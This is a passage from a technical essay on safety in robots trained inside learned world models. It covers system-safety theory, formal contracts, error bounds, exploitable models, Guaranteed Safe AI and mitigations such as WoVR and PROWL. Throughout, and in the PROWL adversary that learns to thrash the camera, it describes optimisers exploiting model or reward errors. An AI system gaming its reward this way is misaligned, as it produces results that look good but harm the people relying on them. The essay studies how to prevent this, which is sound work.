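The comparison is inexact because the two landing programs were wrong about the current state, whereas a world model mainly predicts how the state will change. The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, a case in Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), is closer in this respect. The plant's designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene, a liquid used to warm the reactor, would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. When the two did react, a protective system closed the route to the gas flare, as designed, to keep liquid out. This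 also trapped the gas, and the reactor burst. The prediction that the two would not react had passed its test, but it was no longer true in the conditions where people relied on it.

A more important difference is that none of these accidents involved a search that steered the system towards an incorrect reading of its situation. The lander's legs produced their false signal regardless of how the software would use it, and the software had no objective that recording a touchdown would advance. Engineers could therefore measure how often the signal occurred by unfolding the legs repeatedly. With an optimiser, the chance of acting on a given error depends on how hard it searches, as in the earlier example with rare faulty plans. The landings are good evidence that parts can pass their tests and still make an unsafe system, but they don't show whether search turns rare errors into common ones.

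Leveson does describe something like a search at the level of organisations. Drawing on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, she argues in her 2004 report that people under pressure to cut costs keep adapting how they work, and that this is an optimisation process rather than random drift. Each saving looks harmless by itself, but together they use up the safety margin until a small slip can cause a disaster. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, economic pressure had led the plant to turn off its refrigeration, one of its protections. This resembles an optimiser more closely than a faulty touchdown signal does, because the search for savings moves the plant towards its limits. The comparison is still loose, since nobody there was ranking options by a learned model's predictions.

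### When two features work alone but not together

Software engineers have a more formal way of describing the problem, which they call feature interaction. Let feature A have the requirement φ_A and feature B the requirement φ_B. Write A ⊨ φ_A for "A meets its requirement", and A ⊕ B for the two running together. The features interact badly if

A ⊨ φ_A and B ⊨ φ_B, but A ⊕ B ⊭ φ_A ∧ φ_B

In words, each feature meets its own requirement alone, but the combination breaks at least one of them.

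The classic examples come from telephones. Suppose Ann's line has a feature that must never let her be connected to Cara, and Bob's line has one that forwards his calls to Cara. When Ann dials Bob, the blocking feature checks the number and allows the call, and the forwarding feature then sends it to Cara. This violates the blocking feature's requirement, although each feature would pass any test that ran it alone.

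In a more alarming case from Leveson's slides, several aircraft were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, a navy pilot flying one of them aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

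The definition also fits a world model and an optimiser. Let φ_A be the requirement that the model's errors average zero over the plans people use it for, and φ_B the requirement that the planner returns the plan with the highest prediction. In the earlier example with 256 plans and ordinary errors, the model meets φ_A when a tester picks plans at random. When the planner picks the plan, the model's error on it averages about 2.0, which violates φ_A. The planner causes this violation by meeting φ_B.

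Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for failures caused by interactions between features in two versions of an industrial self-driving system. The system combined four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These can issue conflicting commands, for example when cruise control tries to speed up as a pedestrian steps into the road, so the system also needs rules for choosing between them. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and selects promising test scenarios, to find simulated situations where the combination broke a safety requirement. The algorithm selected scenarios based on how much of the system they exercised and on signs that one feature was interfering with another. It found more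 than twice as many interaction failures as two standard ways of guiding the search. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that the failures came from real faults, which they had not found by analysing the features and their requirements. The study compared search methods, so it doesn't show how often a car would have such a failure on the road.

Four features make six pairs, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950 (n features make n(n−1)/2), and each pair may need testing in many situations. Even if testers check every pair, they can miss failures that need three features at once. Suppose Ann forwards her calls to Bob, Bob forwards his to Cara, and Cara forwards hers to Ann. If any two of these settings are active, every call reaches a phone that rings, but if all three are active, calls go round in a circle and no phone rings. Testers would have to check triples to find such failures, and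 a hundred features make 161,700 triples. According to Leveson, the assumption that engineers can examine interactions in pairs is one of several that no longer hold for tightly connected systems full of software.

A robot with a learned reward has at least three parts that could interact in this way. In the drawer system that Chandra and colleagues built, a classifier judged whether each predicted state counted as success. An odd movement could make the world model produce a blurred picture of the drawer, which the classifier could mistake for an open drawer. A correct world model would never produce the blurred picture, a correct classifier would give the optimiser nothing to gain from it, and without an optimiser the odd movement would be too rare to matter. With all three parts as they are, training would teach the policy to make the odd movement. Testing this system as a whole is difficult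 because there are so many movements and situations to try. The number of combinations of parts is not an obstacle, since three parts form only one triple.

### Whether some part was faulty all along

An obvious objection is that in each of these cases something was wrong with a part or its requirements, and that calling this an "interaction" just renames an ordinary fault. If that is right, engineers need to write better requirements and test the parts against them, and they don't need a new theory of accidents.

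The JPL board's account of the Mars landing supports this. Leveson holds that the legs and the software both performed correctly, but the board describes software errors. A sentence in the system requirements barred the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. Engineers left that sentence out when they turned the requirements into a more detailed specification for the software. The board says that a unit test, which checks one piece of software by itself, would have caught the problem if protection against the false signals had been a software requirement. A critic could likewise say that the rule at Warsaw requiring two compressed landing gears was simply a bad one.

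Leveson replies that failure only has meaning relative to a requirement. The lander's software met its specification, and its developers had been told that such signals would mean a landing. She agrees there was a mistake, but places it in the design of the overall system. Her definition also keeps the argument from becoming circular. If any behaviour that contributes to an accident counted as a failure, "accidents only happen when parts fail" would be true by definition and wouldn't help someone whose parts had passed all their tests.

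Leveson also argues in her 2026 article that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, so the software does exactly what its developers intended. She supports "most" with her own earlier book and a paper from 1992, which are thin evidence about present-day software. But if she is right, more testing against the same requirements would miss the main cause of these losses. Engineers would have to derive the requirements for each part from the losses they want to avoid.

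The two sides agree that the lander's software lacked a requirement it needed. They disagree about whether anyone could have written that requirement by studying the software alone, and Leveson has the better case. An engineer writing it would have had to know that the legs produce false signals as they unfold and that the code would remember them. The people who tested the legs knew about the signals, but the board found that the software designers didn't. Even the missing sentence, which the board says was meant to guard against such signals, didn't mention them.

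There is also no single answer to which part was faulty. The project could have filtered the sensors' output, started reading them later or cleared the stored value. Starting later would have conflicted with another sensible requirement, to begin reading early so that the processor's workload stayed constant. The critics are still right that an ordinary test of one part can check the missing requirement once somebody has worked it out.

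The answer affects what a world model's specification should say. Suppose the specification allows an average error of up to 0.85. In the earlier worked example, the model with one dangerous plan in 1,000 has an average error of 0.81, so it meets the specification and, by Leveson's definition, hasn't failed. The critics have a stronger case here than with the lander, because a world model is meant to predict what will happen. This one predicts that the drawer will open, but the front comes off instead, and that is an error whether or not an optimiser ever uses the model.

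However, every learned model makes some errors, so a requirement that the model is never wrong would rule out every model. Engineers have to decide which errors they can tolerate, and this depends on the optimiser. The dangerous plans hardly affect a planner that compares 10 plans, but they ruin the choices of one that compares 10,000. The model's average error is the same in both cases, so engineers can't judge from it whether the model is good enough.

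If the fault lies in the world model alone, a more accurate model would fix it, and the people who build planners can ignore the problem. If the fault lies in the combination, whoever specifies the model also has to state what kind of search it is for, including how many plans the search compares and how unusual they can be. Anyone who changes the search would then have to test the model again.

That would be easy to forget, because giving a planner more computing time leaves the world model and its test score unchanged. Leveson describes accidents that began this way, when one part of a system changed and the other parts were not changed to match. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4 but used the same software to track its motion. The new path broke one of the software's assumptions, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

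## The view that stronger tests of the parts can be enough

The software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 worked only for certain flight paths. If its specification had listed that condition, an engineer could have compared it with the new rocket's path and found the conflict on paper. Some computer scientists want to specify world models in the same way. They accept that a good score on a held-out test guarantees little, because the test measures an average over recorded data. But they argue that with the right guarantee for each part, a guarantee for the whole system follows by logic or arithmetic.

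### Contracts between the parts

The logical version uses assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees. *Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition, under which a component meets its contract if it delivers G whenever its surroundings satisfy A, regardless of how it behaves when they don't.

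Suppose the robot's gripper must never come within 1 centimetre of the drawer's top edge. The engineers could write two contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| World model | No movement is longer than 5 cm, and nobody else touches the drawer | The gripper stays within 1 cm of its predicted path |
| Planner | The gripper stays within 1 cm of its predicted path | The gripper stays at least 1 cm from the top edge |

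The planner can meet its contract by rejecting any plan whose predicted path comes within 2 centimetres of the edge. If it also refuses every movement longer than 5 centimetres, whatever the model predicts, then the world model's assumption about movements holds. The model's predictions are then accurate enough for the planner to keep the gripper clear of the edge. The combined system's one remaining assumption is that nobody else touches the drawer. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general formula for combining contracts this way, which produces the strongest contract that a system satisfies if each component meets its own.

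It matters that the planner's limit on movements is unconditional. If the planner kept movements short only when the predictions were accurate, and the predictions were accurate only when the movements were short, the movements could be long and the predictions inaccurate without either part breaking its contract.

This argument holds whether the planner compares 10 plans or 10,000, so a contract of this kind would remove the worry that more computing time invalidates the world model's test without anyone noticing. Engineers can also swap in a new planner without testing the world model again, provided the new planner needs no stronger assumptions than the old one and provides guarantees at least as strong.

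In the earlier example with 256 plans, the model's guarantee of zero average error assumed that plans are chosen without regard to its errors. The planner breaks that assumption, so the example is not a counterexample to composition.

A contract for the Mars lander's touchdown software could have stated the software's assumption that two positive readings in a row occur only on the ground. The people who had tested the legs could then have corrected that assumption, but only if someone had thought to write it down.

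Guarantees about learned components are rarely certain, so *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems that contain them, also defines the probability that a contract holds over a distribution of runs. A run violates the contract only if the assumption is true and the guarantee is false, so a high probability may just mean that the assumption was rarely true. The probability also applies only to that distribution of runs, and an optimiser changes the distribution.

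### A bound that holds for every policy

In the arithmetical version of this view, a limit on the model's one-step errors implies a limit on the error in a policy's value. Kearns and Singh proved the basic result, the simulation lemma, in 2002 while studying exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the best possible version.

For a given state and action, the true dynamics T and the learned dynamics T′ each assign probabilities to the possible next states. The total variation distance between them is the share of probability that T′ assigns to the wrong next states. If a pull opens the drawer 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest distance over all states and actions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly. Let H be the effective horizon 1/(1−γ),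 which is also the highest value any policy can have.

The proof tracks how much the real and imagined futures overlap. After one step they share at least 1 − δ of their probability, and each further step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.01 that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The shared part earns the same reward in both, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding this up with discounting gives, for every policy π,

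|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ H(H−1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

The original lemma has the looser bound δH(H−1). Lobel and Parr trace the difference to an assumption in the usual proof that the model can misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step. After 200 steps with δ = 0.01, that amounts to twice as much probability as there is. For δ = 0.01 the bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon, which is also the highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
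|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original bound is useless in the last row, since no value can be wrong by more than 1,000.

The bound covers every policy, including the one the optimiser chooses, so it holds however much the optimiser searches. The rare fault from the earlier example would also show up in the bound, because δ is a maximum, so a model that badly mispredicts even one movement has a large δ.

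Lobel and Parr also bound how much the optimiser can lose. At worst, the model overrates the chosen policy by the full bound and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most twice the bound. At a horizon of 10 this is about 1.7 out of 10, which an engineer might accept. At a horizon of 100 it is 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

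### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

An optimiser can do without accurate values if the model puts the policies in the right order. A world model that underrates everything by half would still lead it to the best policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is about whether a model can be wrong and still keep the order. In symbols, T and T′ are exploitable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

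J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The paper proves that this always happens if the optimiser can choose from a rich enough set of policies, meaning one that contains some policy along with all small adjustments to it. The only exceptions are when the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or when one of the two sets of dynamics gives all policies the same value.

A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. Slightly changing these probabilities changes the policy's real return and its return in the model. Unless the two returns respond to all the probabilities in the same proportions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in some neighbourhood of policies, the two returns rise and fall together there. Each return is a ratio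 of polynomials in the probabilities, so if the returns rise and fall together in one neighbourhood, they do so everywhere, and the model ranks all policies correctly.

The theorem still applies if the optimiser considers only policies close to the best one, or only policies that are almost deterministic, so sensible training doesn't avoid it. However, the theorem doesn't show how large the reversals are. Even a model whose probabilities are wrong only in the ninth decimal place is exploitable in this sense, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

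The theorem does not apply to some short lists of policies, but the paper identifies no general condition that guarantees this. Wrong rewards are easier to deal with when the list is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that almost any finite list of policies has an imperfect reward function that never reverses the policies' true order.

The more useful result sets a tolerance. Call a pair of dynamics ε-exploitable if they reverse some pair of policies by more than ε on both sides. Such a reversal needs the model to be wrong by more than 2ε about the two policies together, so it is impossible if the simulation lemma limits each error to ε. Solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon

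H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Up to this effective horizon, no reversal exceeds ε, whatever the set of policies. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. At a horizon of 100, the same model can have reversals of about 50 out of a possible 100. For ε = 1 the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so a safe horizon of 101 steps, roughly ten times as long, requires δ = 0.0001, which means a model a hundred times as accurate.

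The paper's proof that this limit can't be improved is easy to restate using the drawer. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 for every step it holds the drawer open. A pinch grip never slips. A hook grip slips on 1% of steps, and then the drawer shuts for good. The world model swaps the two grips' slip rates. At a horizon of 100, pinching is worth 100 and hooking about 50, but the model predicts the reverse. The optimiser therefore chooses the hook and gets only about half the reward it could have had, even though none of the model's one-step predictions was off by more than one percentage point.

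Most errors do less harm than this. The paper compares small examples at a horizon of 10, with policies that differ in a single probability. A model with δ = 0.81 produced reversals of at most 0.66, where the bound allows 8.79. A more accurate model, with δ = 0.64, produced reversals of up to 4.35. A model that only blurred the true dynamics, with δ = 0.14, produced none. The size of the worst error limits the damage but predicts it poorly, because the damage also depends heavily on where the errors fall.

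### Accuracy only where decisions depend on it

That suggests asking for accuracy only where it affects decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. Planners often evaluate a policy by repeatedly updating an estimate v of how much each state is worth. The new estimate for a state is the average of

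r + γv(s′)

over the actions the policy might take and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v, if they always give the same updates. For planning with those policies and functions, it makes no difference which of the two models the planner uses.

This can require much less than full accuracy. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. If the planner uses only ten functions v, models that give it perfect updates for every policy can still vary in up to 36,000 of those numbers. A model of the drawer could get the wallpaper and the shadows wrong without affecting any choice of grip.

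Grimm and colleagues also show that when models are too simple to capture everything, the one that best fits the recorded transitions may not be value equivalent to reality, even though another model of the same size is. Choosing between models by prediction error can therefore pick the worse one for planning. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise argues that standard training may use a model's capacity on details irrelevant to the task. Grimm and colleagues think value equivalence helps to explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model.

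But the definition depends on the two sets, which somebody has to choose. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. If the engineers choose policies that pull the handle, a model can be value equivalent for all of them and still be wrong about hooking the top edge. The guarantee no longer holds once the optimiser tries the hook. To cover every policy, it is enough to check one policy for each action, but each check still has to cover every state.

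The same issue arises when the system learns its reward from data. The usual measure of harm here is regret, the amount by which the chosen policy's true return falls short of the best available. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy with high regret can still result. Penalising the policy for straying from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem.

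The earlier example with rare faulty plans shows how both results can be true. The model overrates a faulty plan by 15, but only one plan in 1,000 is faulty, so the fault adds just 0.015 to the average error. An average error below 0.001 would guarantee that the model overrates no such plan by more than 1. If only one plan in a million were faulty, the same guarantee would require an average error below 0.000001. An adequate pass mark therefore depends on how rare the rarest relevant plan is in the data, which the tester usually doesn't know.

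Low average error is more informative in simpler problems. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) deals with single choices, not sequences of them, and its measure of error counts every available action in each state. It also assumes that the best action usually beats the runner-up by a clear gap. Under those conditions, the chance of choosing a wrong action is at most a constant times

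(mean squared error)^(α/(3−2α))

where α is between 0 and 1, and is higher when near-ties are rarer. With α close to 1, the limit shrinks almost in proportion to the error. With α = 0.5, the error has to fall sixteenfold to halve it. A robot's rollouts are a harder case, because its choices affect which states it meets next.

### Whether anyone can measure the worst error

The main objection to this view is practical. The simulation lemma and the safe horizon both need δ, the worst error over all states and actions, and a finite test of a large learned model doesn't provide it.

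If the model predicts that a grip never slips for one action in one state, a tester needs about 300 trials without a slip to be 95% confident that the real chance of slipping is below 1%. Dividing the range of each of a robot arm's seven joints into ten positions gives ten million arm positions. Running 300 one-second trials of one action in each would take about 95 years, even with the drawer's position and the lighting held fixed. Testers need far fewer trials if they know that similar states lead to similar outcomes, but similar states often lead to different outcomes when the gripper touches something.

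δ is also an awkward measure for robots. If the drawer always stops at 20.0 centimetres and the model always predicts 20.1, the two distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1, the worst possible score. Lobel and Parr mention related work that measures errors by distance, which suits robots better. But those bounds grow with the factor by which each step can multiply an existing error, and contact makes this factor large.

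Value equivalence reduces this burden, but the tester then has to know where the optimiser's search will lead, which depends on how hard it searches.

One reply is to restrict the optimiser enough that an ordinary test limits its average error. If the optimiser makes no plan more than C times as common as it was in the test data, the model's average error on the optimiser's plans is at most C times its average error in the test. Picking the best of N plans drawn from the same source as the test data makes no plan more than N times as common. With 10 plans, the fault that added 0.015 to the average error can add at most 0.15 to the average error of the chosen plan. With 1,000 or more, the limit is the full 15. Average error therefore provides a useful guarantee only for modest searches. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a rollout, because a policy that makes each action at most twice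 as likely can make a ten-step sequence 1,024 times as likely.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which analyses this kind of selection for language models, replaces the mean squared error with a "tilted" average that gives extra weight to large errors. The setting β controls the extra weight, and β = 0 gives the ordinary mean. The usual formula for such an average is (1/β) ln E[exp(β × error²)]. In the example with rare faulty plans, the fault raises the mean squared error from 1.0 to 1.2, but the tilted average with β = 0.1 from 1.1 to 156. This makes the fault much easier to detect, but no average can detect it if the test contains no faulty plans.

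Engineers can also shorten the horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues, who found that a planner with little data should use a shorter effective horizon than the task calls for. But at the safe horizon of 11 steps, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so it would barely affect the plan. Keeping individual rollouts short is a different measure, which changes how the system uses the model but not its objective. A coarser model can partly solve the problem of distant rewards. If one prediction covers ten small movements, a horizon of 100 movements becomes 10 predictions. With δ = 0.01 for each prediction, the worst-case error falls from half of the highest possible value to about 8%. Whether a coarse model can be that accurate depends on the task.

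### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious reply is to prove the guarantee instead of testing for it, at least in restricted domains. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems that come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or keeps the probability of harm below a stated limit. They argue that tests alone can't support such a guarantee, because any test assumes that the system will later meet inputs like those in the test.

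Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof about a world model is reliable only if the model is accurate. They rank ways of building world models from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator, like most of the world models described so far, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 the model is a provably sound simplification of physical law. They also show how model error weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 100 steps, an ε of 0.01 guarantees only a 37% probability of safety, and a 99% guarantee requires an ε of about 0.0001.

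Unlike testing, the proposal can address the objection about worst errors, because its model doesn't have to be precise. The model can give a range of outcomes, such as "the drawer moves between 0 and 3 centimetres", and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which nobody can predict exactly. A model with wide enough ranges can be right everywhere, but if the ranges are too wide, the verifier can't approve any useful plan.

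Dalrymple and colleagues respond to critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, although explicit assumptions can still be false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate enough models are possible. This is less convincing, because such an AI needs accuracy only along the path of its own plan, while a safety proof needs a model that holds in every situation the system might reach.

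By mid-2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple was describing a world model made up of explicit scientific statements that serve as premises for proofs. Unlike a learned simulator, it doesn't produce rollouts. Neural networks may appear in a proof if the proof also bounds their error. For example, the equations for a flowing liquid are hard to solve, but it is easy to check how far a proposed solution departs from them. He thinks safety cases based on such proofs are possible where people can reliably audit the specification, and he estimates that tasks with suitably exact specifications make up 5 to 12% of GDP.

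The main attempt to build this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed until 2026. It has changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would no longer fund a dedicated machine-learning team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to completion. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, says that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers"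 had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027. Dalrymple said in the interview that its work on world modelling was on schedule but still almost entirely theoretical.

Guarantees on parts have the best record in software. Ammann points to HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But a program interacts mostly with other programs and chips, which people designed to follow written rules. A drawer with sticky runners has no such specification, so someone has to learn a model of its behaviour from data and then find out how wrong that model can be. ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for moving to cybersecurity, so the move is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems had failed. However, the first demonstrations from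 ARIA's programme will now avoid the hardest part of the problem.

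## The view that the coupling can be made safe in training and use

Many engineers who train robots inside learned world models assume the model is wrong in places and try to control how the optimiser uses it. Zhou and colleagues took this position in their February 2026 paper on WoVR, the forerunner of WoVR+. They expect any world model to predict some successes that wouldn't happen in reality, so they ask how training can stay reliable despite these errors.

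### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which limits the growth of errors along a rollout. The system acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy in the world model for a few steps from each, and trains the policy on these short rollouts. A learned value function estimates the rewards that would follow the last step.

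Because the branches start at points throughout the task, the policy can practise pulling a drawer without first imagining the approach to it. With the 1% error per step from the earlier example, the probability distributions over real and imagined futures still overlap by at least 95% after 5 steps. Janner and colleagues used single-step branches on some simulated walking tasks, and on others lengthened the branches to 15 or 25 steps during training. According to Zhou and colleagues, the recent system VLA-MBPO applies the same idea to robot policies that take images and instructions.

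Short branches reduce the compounding of errors, but they don't correct an error in the next step or in the value estimate at the end. In Borderworld, a single imagined step into the border was enough to spread false values.

### Replanning after every step

Replanning after every action also limits how much errors compound. In the earlier example of growing errors, a 20-step rollout can be off by 187 millimetres, but a 3-step rollout can be off by only about 3.6 millimetres, and the next rollout starts from the current camera image.

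Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, checked whether a planner of this kind exploits its world model. Their planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and replans. They tested a version that plans 15 steps ahead on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed only a little. They think this is probably because the planner doesn't look far ahead, and say replanning may also help.

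So exploitation is not inevitable. But this was one task, and Spieler and Behnke warn that their models of other tasks may be less accurate. Their planner also searches very little, making 75 one-step predictions before each action, while PlaNet, a sampling planner they compared it with, makes 120,000. In the earlier example with rare faulty plans, a planner that compares only ten plans is also barely affected. When Spieler and Behnke made a related version of their planner look further ahead or adjust its plans more times, its real performance fell on some tasks. They suggest an inaccurate model may be the reason.

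Replanning corrects the planner's starting point but leaves its world model unchanged. If the model predicts that hooking the drawer's top edge will open it, a new photograph of the gripper beside the edge won't change that prediction. The planner will choose the hook again, and the damage will appear in an observation only after the front panel has come off.

### Retraining on the current policy's data

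To remove the false prediction itself, the model needs data on what the optimiser actually does. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory. Let π be the policy the optimiser chose and π* a better one that it missed. The real shortfall splits into three parts:

J_T(π*) − J_T(π) = [J_T(π*) − J_T′(π*)] + [J_T′(π*) − J_T′(π)] + [J_T′(π) − J_T(π)]

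The middle bracket is zero or negative if π is the best policy in the model. The left-hand bracket is how much the model underestimates the better policy, and recordings of varied, competent behaviour can keep it small. The right-hand bracket is how much the model overestimates π. Keeping that small requires data from π, which nobody can collect until the optimiser has chosen π.

Ross and Bagnell therefore repeat the whole process. In each round, they collect half the new data from a fixed source of exploratory behaviour and half from the current policy, add it to all the earlier data, refit the model and plan again. If a policy exploits an error in the model, running that policy produces the data that corrects the error. If some model of the chosen type could fit the data from every round, then over enough rounds the average error of the successive models on their own policies' data also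 becomes small.

This guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one. It also requires running each policy in the real environment, including those that exploit the model. For example, a robot may have to break a drawer by hooking its edge before its world model learns to predict the damage.

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) try to find such errors before a task policy does. They train an adversary, a second policy whose reward grows with the world model's prediction error. The adversary plays Minecraft while the world model predicts the result of each action. They store the sequences with the worst errors, then train the world model on a mixture of these and recordings of human play.

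Güzel and colleagues compared PROWL's adversarial training with the same amount of extra training on games played by a fixed imitator of human players. On failures that adversaries in other runs had found, the original model's error was 0.83 on their scale, the comparison model's was 0.73 and PROWL's was 0.68, so about 70% of the improvement came without an adversary. On three kinds of building task that the original training had left out, PROWL's error was only 2.5% below the comparison model's. They ran each setting once. They also did not train a policy for any task in the improved model, so the experiment doesn't show whether policies would exploit it less.

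The adversary could also exploit its own reward. A penalty kept its play close to human play, and when Güzel and colleagues weakened the penalty, the adversary learned to thrash the camera about. This caused large prediction errors but taught the world model little of use. Even a well-restrained adversary is rewarded for large errors of any kind, while a task optimiser benefits only from errors that raise predicted reward. For a robot, a slight mistake about whether the gripper is holding the handle could matter more than a badly blurred background.

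### What the precautions add in WoVR

WoVR combines short rollouts with retraining. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks that stands in for the real world here. In the harder version of the test, the starting policy had learned from only one demonstration per task.

For each suite, Zhou and colleagues ran the starting policy 1,500 times and trained a world model on the results. They then improved the policy inside the frozen world model. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs the policy several times from the same starting point and makes the actions in the better runs more likely. Next they ran the improved policy 1,000 times in the simulator, retrained the world model on the enlarged data set and resumed training the policy.

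Some of the imagined rollouts, which Zhou and colleagues call keyframe-initialised rollouts, began partway through a task, near the point where the starting policy usually failed. Because these rollouts began from recorded images just before the difficult moment, early errors were less likely to turn a real failure into an imagined success.

Zhou and colleagues compared WoVR with WMPO, an earlier method that trains in imagination, and with GRPO trained directly in the simulator. Each method had a budget of 2,500 simulator runs per suite. The right-hand column covers Spatial and Object, the two suites on which they also tested WoVR with parts removed.

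| Method | Average success, all four suites | Average success, Spatial and Object |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Practice in the simulator | 44.6% | 55.9% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 66.6% |
| WoVR, all 2,500 runs from the starting policy | not tested | 77.5% |
| WoVR without keyframe starts | not tested | 79.7% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 82.5% |

The two methods differed most on the suite of long tasks, where WMPO left success unchanged at 13.8% and WoVR raised it to 35.8%. A stronger starting policy left less room for improvement, and average success rose from 88.1% to 92.4% with WMPO and to 96.0% with WoVR.

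Practice in the simulator gave only a modest result because the budget was small. A world model can turn 2,500 recordings into far more imagined practice. In the later bottle-handling test, practice in the simulator continued until it stopped helping, and it worked slightly better than practice in the world model.

The precautions can't be credited with all of WoVR's lead over WMPO, because the two methods also use different world models. Collecting the last 1,000 runs with the current policy instead of the starting policy added 5.0 percentage points, and keyframe starts added 2.8. If these effects add up, they explain about half of the 15.9-point lead. The rest may come from WoVR's better video model or from other differences between the methods. Zhou and colleagues tested features that keep the video stable, such as always giving the model the first image of the episode, but they measured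 only image and video quality. No experiment combines WMPO's world model with WoVR's precautions.

By the same estimate, WoVR without either precaution would reach about 75%, some 25 points above the starting policy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to need only a reasonably good world model, and the precautions add further gains. This fits the view that better components improve the combined system, although nobody has shown that an ordinary test score would have predicted the improvement.

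Still, the training curves suggest that the precautions deal with a real problem. Before the retraining, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, but afterwards the two curves were closer together.

Some of the benefit carries over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks was 51.1% at the start, 64.5% with WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. For opening a drawer, the arm succeeded in 14, 18 and 19 of 30 attempts respectively, so the two methods differed by a single attempt. On a less precise arm, the AgileX Piper, WoVR raised the average only from 15.5% to 28.9%.

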